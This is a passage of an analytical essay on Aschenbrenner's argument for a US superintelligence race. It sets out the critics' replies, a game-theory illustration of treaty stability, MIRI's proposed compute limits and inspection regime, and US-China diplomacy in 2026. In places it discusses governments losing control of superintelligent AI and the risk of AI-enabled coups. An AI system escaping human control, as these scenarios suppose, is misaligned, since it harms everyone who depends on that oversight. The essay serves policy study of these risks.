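Aschenbrenner replies that private companies would be even less likely to stop, but he does not claim that the government would decide well. In his example, officials are considering a three-month delay over ambiguous safety tests when they receive intelligence reports that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. Such reports could quickly make officials stop counting on a large lead, even if the reports were wrong.

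Two episodes from the Cold War and the Second World War cannot prove that a government would never slow down. America gave up biological weapons in 1969, during its rivalry with the Soviet Union. But it lost little, because it still had nuclear weapons. A country that regarded superintelligence as the most powerful weapon ever built would find restraint much harder. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, treats the atomic bomb as a warning of how states adopt such a technology and then become locked into it.

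Critics with a background in international relations add that pursuing dominance can shorten a country's lead. Power transition theorists think war becomes most likely when a rising state challenges the dominant one, as Germany challenged Britain before 1914. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz considered a world with two great powers safer than one with a single dominant power, because two powers can watch and respond to each other. Scholars still argue about this, but a country that seeks overwhelming superiority gives its rivals strong reasons to arm and form alliances against it.

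Dominance also achieves less than people expect. America was at its most powerful in the decade after the Soviet collapse, yet it could not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998. It later failed in Afghanistan against an enemy with far worse technology. The Gulf War, Aschenbrenner's main example, had a limited aim that suited a short campaign. Superintelligence might make victory so easy that these limits on dominance no longer mattered, but an American lead would then look even more threatening to other countries.

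How long a lead would last depends on how suddenly superintelligence arrives. If AI improves smoothly, a rival a few months behind will have systems almost as good, and a dictatorship could use them to entrench itself. If there is a sudden jump, the leader may gain a permanent advantage. Some critics of AGI realism concede that they would then want America to win. But a sudden jump would also leave America very little time to work on safety.

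### What to do if rivals will not cooperate

Clare mainly objected that Futerman treats a problem of incentives as a choice between stories. Clare quoted the paragraph in which Aschenbrenner rejects a treaty because states could break out of it, and Futerman admitted he had missed it. Futerman still thought Aschenbrenner had dismissed the idea with far too little argument, since restraint might be stable among states that care more about safety than dominance.

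Clare agreed that Aschenbrenner is too dismissive of cooperation. But he wanted Futerman to show that the national framing is more dangerous on balance, because attempts at cooperation also carry risks, such as the spread of dangerous technology or a lasting authoritarian order. Futerman pointed to Sears's cases and said Aschenbrenner offers no comparable record of the national framing making the world safer. He also saw no reason to assume that global cooperation is more likely than a race to lead to lasting dictatorship. Seth Herd, another commenter, accepted that Aschenbrenner neglects the alternatives but thought, with great uncertainty, that Aschenbrenner was more likely to be right about what to do.

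Readers who like the shared framing could still doubt that governments would adopt it. Futerman answers that experts have sometimes changed how states see a threat, as they did with the ozone hole and nuclear winter. He thinks people who work on AI safety are well placed to do the same, because they have more money than the nuclear scientists had and some already hold influential jobs. AI companies have publicly acknowledged that their products might threaten humanity, which makes it harder for them to deny the danger as oil companies did. Halting AGI would also disrupt far fewer lives than drastically cutting carbon emissions. These are reasons to think the effort could succeed, but they don't show that it probably would.

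Plan A's authors are not very hopeful either. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, they individually give it a 3 to 15% chance of happening, and they put the chance that the agreement would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years at about 48%. Friedman objects that they assume the political change on which their plan depends. They still recommend it, and a proposal with poor odds can be worth pursuing if the alternatives are worse, but Aschenbrenner could make the same argument for the Project.

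One reader asked Futerman what alternative to Aschenbrenner's approach remained if neither a pause nor the shared framing was likely. The reader thought other measures faced too much political opposition and had come to favour winning over national security officials, though he expected this to lead more or less inevitably to an AI Manhattan Project. Futerman replied that the failure of a treaty would not make a race the best remaining choice. Governments could still set technical standards, require tests for dangerous capabilities, commission international scientific reports and impose legal duties on companies. None of these measures requires declaring an emergency, and Futerman fears the national framing would displace them.

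Aschenbrenner accepts that regulation may be appropriate if AI develops slowly. In an intelligence explosion, he expects the situation to change every week, much faster than regulators could write and enforce standards. Futerman has some sympathy with the objection that Aschenbrenner's timetable may leave too little time to build international cooperation. He answers that even a temporary slowdown would give countries more time, and that America took only about a year to draw up and negotiate the Baruch Plan, its 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected.

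## Whether an agreement with China could hold

Aschenbrenner's main objection to a treaty is that somebody would break it, so more time for diplomacy would not satisfy him. He makes this case in one paragraph of his chapter on China.

### The case against a treaty

Governments would sign such a treaty only if they took the dangers of superintelligence seriously. Aschenbrenner thinks that any government that does will also understand how valuable superintelligence is, and will believe that a country a few months behind could stay behind for good. Each side would then be tempted to resume work in secret and would suspect the other of doing so. Because breaking out of the agreement would be easy, he concludes that restraint would be extremely unstable if the race was close, at least in the early period around superintelligence. He adds that climate treaties have done badly, even though climate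 change seems to him a far easier problem.

In a note, Aschenbrenner argues that a ban on superintelligence would be unstable because the first country to cheat could threaten everyone else, as it could in a world with no nuclear weapons. He contrasts this with the 1980s, when America and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals but each kept thousands of weapons, so neither could have overpowered the other by secretly building more. He also says the Washington Naval Treaty and other arms limits after the First World War made a fast-changing military situation less stable.

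The comparison works only if a cheat can get far ahead before anyone notices. Neither the paragraph nor the note discusses inspections or how long a secret project could stay hidden. The huge training clusters that Aschenbrenner expects would be hard to hide, though a cheat might need only much smaller ones.

Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once America was clearly winning, partly to prevent a last-ditch attack on Western projects. He expects China to accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology because it would know it had lost. He cites the nuclear non-proliferation regime as a precedent.

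That precedent doesn't fit very well. By the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads, and it sponsored the treaty together with America and Britain. The two superpowers agreed to keep the bomb from other countries at a time when neither could defeat the other. The Baruch Plan, which America proposed while it alone had the bomb, failed. Aschenbrenner could reply that a lead in superintelligence would be far more decisive than the handful of bombs America had then.

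Aschenbrenner's paragraph on treaties weakens the charge that he leaves cooperation out, since he considers the idea and rejects it, though briefly. But his three-way division still has no place for people who think he was wrong to reject it.

### Whether the race is worth winning

Futerman accepts that governments would see what is at stake, but concludes that both sides would have a reason to negotiate, even if neither feared that AI might escape control. Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligence could destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they were used. If so, Futerman argues, a nuclear power that saw such a project nearing completion might attack it first, so neither side could count on winning. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this danger, and writes in another note that states would have a big incentive to disable enemy data centres before it was too late.

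He thinks an agreement has better prospects than the Baruch Plan did. In his account, the plan failed partly because America already had the bomb, and the Soviets would not stop working on their own until America gave up its weapons. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so nobody would have to disarm first. That difference is real, but a country that believes it is ahead would still be giving up that lead. It might also doubt that its rival would risk a nuclear war by attacking.

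Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, develop this into a general argument against racing. They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival. But they argue that these premises, on which the case for racing depends, make the race self-defeating. If China can steal the results of an American project, America gains no lead, and if China can't steal them, it has more reason to attack. China might hold off if it thought it could win, but then the race would be so close that America would have no time to spare for safety.

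The same premises imply that the technology would be harder to control. An advantage would be decisive only if AI improved too fast for rivals to catch up, and at that speed researchers would have the least time to make it safe. A system that could defeat any foreign army would also give the few people in charge of it enormous power at home, perhaps enough for a coup. To guard against this, Aschenbrenner would put it under a government with courts and a constitution. Katzke and Futerman doubt that those checks would survive a project run quickly and in secret.

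They take no position on how likely it is that people would lose control, but the outcome of one of their examples depends on it. Suppose America thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. A government that cares only about its survival will go ahead. An agreement would reduce the 20%, but only if America believed that China would keep it.

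### An illustration with two states

A simple game with invented numbers shows how much depends on these beliefs. Two states each decide whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, the outcome is worth 0.7 to each. Sole victory is worth 1, and defeat or loss of control is worth 0. If both race and nobody loses control, each has an equal chance of winning.

| Chance that a racer loses control | Both hold back | Race while the rival holds back | Hold back while the rival races | Both race |
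|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |

When the chance of losing control is 0.1, breakout is the better choice, because 0.9 is more than 0.7. Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to both racing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the situation Aschenbrenner describes.

When the chance is 0.4, breakout is worth only 0.6, so a state that trusts its rival to hold back will hold back too. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. The best response to a rival that holds back changes at 0.3. But in both rows, a state that expects its rival to race should race as well, since holding back would get it nothing.

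Katzke and Futerman say that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough. Whether it is depends on how bad the race looks. In the second row, a state should hold back only if it is more than 75% sure that its rival is doing the same. If the chance of losing control were 0.8, it would need to be only 17% sure. With the payoffs in their own paper (10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for a race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for the state left behind), it would need to be only about 11% sure.

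Inspections could also make an agreement hold between states that are less afraid. If inspectors catch a breakout early enough for the other state to rejoin the race on equal terms, the cheat gets 0.45 instead of 0.9. In the first row, cheating is no longer the better choice once inspectors have about a 44% chance of catching it in time. Aschenbrenner worries that the cheat would keep a head start, in which case inspectors would need a higher chance of catching it.

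In an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's essays, one commenter wrote that a treaty would have very good prospects if both governments believed superintelligence was uncontrollable, and that Aschenbrenner's position is stronger if that belief is false. In the game, a treaty holds only if both governments believe it. If Washington put the chance of losing control at 0.1 and Beijing at 0.4, Washington would gain from breaking out of the treaty, and Beijing would expect this and race too. Aschenbrenner is right that a government that understands the dangers of superintelligence will also see the benefits, but those benefits are worth less to a government that expects to lose control of it.

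### What inspectors would have to check

The most detailed plan for such an agreement comes from MIRI, where Bensinger works. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that America and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people continue to use existing AI.

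The plan would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs of more than 10^22. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit, so the ban would cover models well short of the most advanced. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would look for chips already sold, using sales records, power consumption and reports from whistleblowers. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Inspectors would need constant physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring that runs on them.

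Scher and colleagues would also ban research into better general-purpose algorithms. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and its developers could train it without telling anyone. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and they would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The research ban is probably the weakest part of the plan, because ideas are much easier to hide than data centres.

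Political scientists have found that arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be less of a problem for superintelligence, because a project to build it would need enormous data centres and would look different from ordinary commercial AI. In 2024 it was easier to believe that the two would look different. An article on Tencent's news site, 晓静 (2026), *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, gives figures from Aschenbrenner's latest letter to investors. OpenAI's research staff now get about eight days of work from AI agents for every day a human works, up from 0.7 in May 2025. In September 2026 Anthropic used about 15% of its computing power to run its own model, Claude, internally.

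The companies are therefore using the kind of AI they sell to speed up research on its successors. Inspectors would have to check what people were using models for, as well as whether anyone was training a new one. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop before AI could automate AI research, and warned that stopping later would require more invasive controls.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an agreement would have other drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, industry and investors would lose money, and America would give up its lead. Inspections might expose secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers to monitor computers and researchers. Scher and colleagues still consider a race worse on every count that matters to them, including authoritarian rule, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence.

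Scher and colleagues concede that a country that openly left the agreement might be able to build superintelligence before others could stop it, because the chips would still exist. If the coalition scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a country that cheated might need a decade or more, but people would also lose the AI they already use. Their proposal relies instead on sanctions and, if those fail, on unspecified means of disrupting the project. They also admit that leaders who suspected a secret project might consider abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves, which is close to what Aschenbrenner predicts.

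China's agreement would not be enough either. Scher and colleagues estimate that if America and China stopped without making other countries stop too, someone else would catch up in a couple of years.

### The record since 2024

Aschenbrenner expected China to make an all-out effort once it understood what AGI meant. Some later events support him. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes the journalist Stephen Witt's judgement that Chinese spies have targeted AI companies, as Aschenbrenner predicted. Chinese companies also talk openly about AI that improves itself. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

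But a country can steal technology and build better models without racing for a decisive weapon. To jacquesthibs, Chinese AI companies seem to have started believing in AGI but not in superintelligence. If their government thinks the same way, it has less reason to race and less reason to sign a treaty against something it does not expect. China's chip purchases don't suggest panic either. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy, because it was trying to develop its own.

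The Chinese Communist Party has also begun to discuss the danger. In mid-November its theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an intelligence explosion and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication. The article did not call for a slowdown, and it may express only the journal's view. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese officials see only what they could gain from AI.

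At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to a new round of AI safety talks. Former American officials defended the talks in Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, as a way to learn about China's progress and weaknesses. In September the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports. The White House calls this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but it uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the name does not mean that anyone is negotiating limits on superintelligence. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*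 (2026).

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi asked that AI stay under human control. The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". The only concrete commitment, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), is that a human should always take part in decisions on major military action. This limits how armies may use AI but leaves both countries free to build the most powerful systems they can. The MIRI plan would start with roughly this kind of commitment, since Scher and colleagues propose beginning with confidence-building steps and working up to inspections.

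In the same week, the Commerce Department tightened export controls to further restrict Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. AsiaOne also reports Bessent's view that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. America is thus trying both to stay ahead of China and to reach limited agreements with it. Aschenbrenner's argument does not rule out this combination.

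America's lead has shrunk. In 2024 Aschenbrenner noted that a Chinese model had matched OpenAI's GPT-4 more than a year after its release. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if America stopped. The smaller lead supports Aschenbrenner's fear of a close race, in which he thinks a treaty would be least stable. It weakens his alternative just as much, which depends on a healthy lead for safety work and a decisive one for bargaining with China.

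Neither the Project nor the coalition of democracies had appeared by December 2026. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, but Bessent was still counting on private companies two years later. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, the research organisation RAND has advised America to pursue an advantage over its rivals while also developing the technology to verify an agreement, in case it decides it needs one.

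Aschenbrenner now expects "full-on superintelligence in 2028", according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026). If he is right, the American and Chinese governments have about two years to go from having an incident channel to having inspectors in each other's data centres. America would have the same two years to set up the Project and turn its lead of months into a healthy one.
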